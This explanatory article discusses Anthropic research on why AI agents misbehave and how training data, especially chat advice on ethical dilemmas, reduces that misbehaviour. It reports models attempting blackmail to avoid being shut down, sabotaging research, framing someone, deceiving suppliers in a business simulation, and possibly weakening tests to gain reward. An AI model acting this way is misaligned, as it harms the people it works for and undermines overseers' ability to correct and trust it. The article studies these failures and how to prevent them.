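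Anthropic has studied more directly how restraint carries over from chat. In 2025 it placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where an agent could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one scenario, an agent that handles a company's email discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him.

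In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible reasons for such behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like this, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training.

They now think the gap in the safety training was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its data for teaching good conduct came from ordinary chat-based RLHF with no tool use. Such data had been enough for models that people used mainly for conversation.

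The researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of these tests when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way AIs do in science fiction. The name Claude made it more likely to act like the assistant Anthropic had trained. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so this isn't the whole explanation.

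A model that behaved well in conversation could still attempt blackmail once it had an email account and a goal. This is the strongest evidence that approval in chat isn't enough for agents.

### Ten thousand good examples

The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of how an agent should behave. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

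It lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Choosing the transcripts by their scores from the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, worked even less well. The researchers believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of good conduct in this setting.

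Better examples made a much larger difference. The researchers generated new transcripts with added instructions telling the AI to be open, honest and respectful of rules, or to think carefully about its role. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to behave this way without them. The AI resisted temptation in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often explained why giving in would be wrong. In one, it reasoned that changing some performance data would falsify records, and decided to object openly to the unfair rule behind the problem.

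| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI also gives its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### What advice in chat can teach an agent

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where a set of chat data matched the best result from the agent scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these chats, a user describes a difficult situation, often one where he could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI advises him. The AI never faces a dilemma itself or uses a tool.

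The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated check for misconduct, where training on the agent scenarios had brought little improvement. Anthropic had seen the same weakness in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests. It almost never attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios. Training on near copies of a test can therefore make a model do well on that test while it still misbehaves elsewhere.

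So chat data can improve how agents behave, but not all chat data does. Claude wrote the advice, reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave), and then rewrote its reply. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

These results also came from supervised fine-tuning, without any rater choosing between replies. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, as long as the rewards matched the behavior they wanted. The content of the training seems to matter more than the method. If a developer had raters spend a minute each comparing the same advice, and the raters chose pleasant replies over careful ones, the result might be much weaker.

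The form of the data also mattered a little. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions to their ordinary chat exercises in refusing harmful requests. The tools were useless for the task and a human user was still present, but the model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests. The original failure may therefore have come partly from the model having practised restraint only in prompts that looked like chat.

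Non-chat data also helped. Training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, even though later stages of training often erode earlier gains. But that reinforcement learning had the same goal as the documents, so it was an easier test than long training on software repair would be.

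Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models and mostly with its own tests. The tests cover a few dramatic kinds of misconduct, and a model that never attempts blackmail in them might still misbehave in ways that nobody thought to test.

### Passing one test and failing another

Vending-Bench appears to be such a case. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't attempt blackmail in any of the company's tests. But the models that Andon Labs found deceptive in business, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, all came later. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The accounts of Opus 5's conduct in the Arena appeared days later.

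These findings may be compatible. Blackmail is plainly wrong, whereas some bluffing is normal in negotiations. A model may also treat a simulated business as a game, especially when its instructions tell it to do whatever it takes. Inventing a rival bid to get a lower price from a simulated supplier is then a bit like bluffing at poker. But a company that puts the same model in charge of purchasing would want to know whether the model reliably distinguishes simulated business from real business, which the simulation can't show.

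Good conduct learned from chat may also compete with habits learned from outcome rewards. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage this. A repair agent could give a user excellent advice about honesty and still learn to weaken the tests if its training rewarded that.
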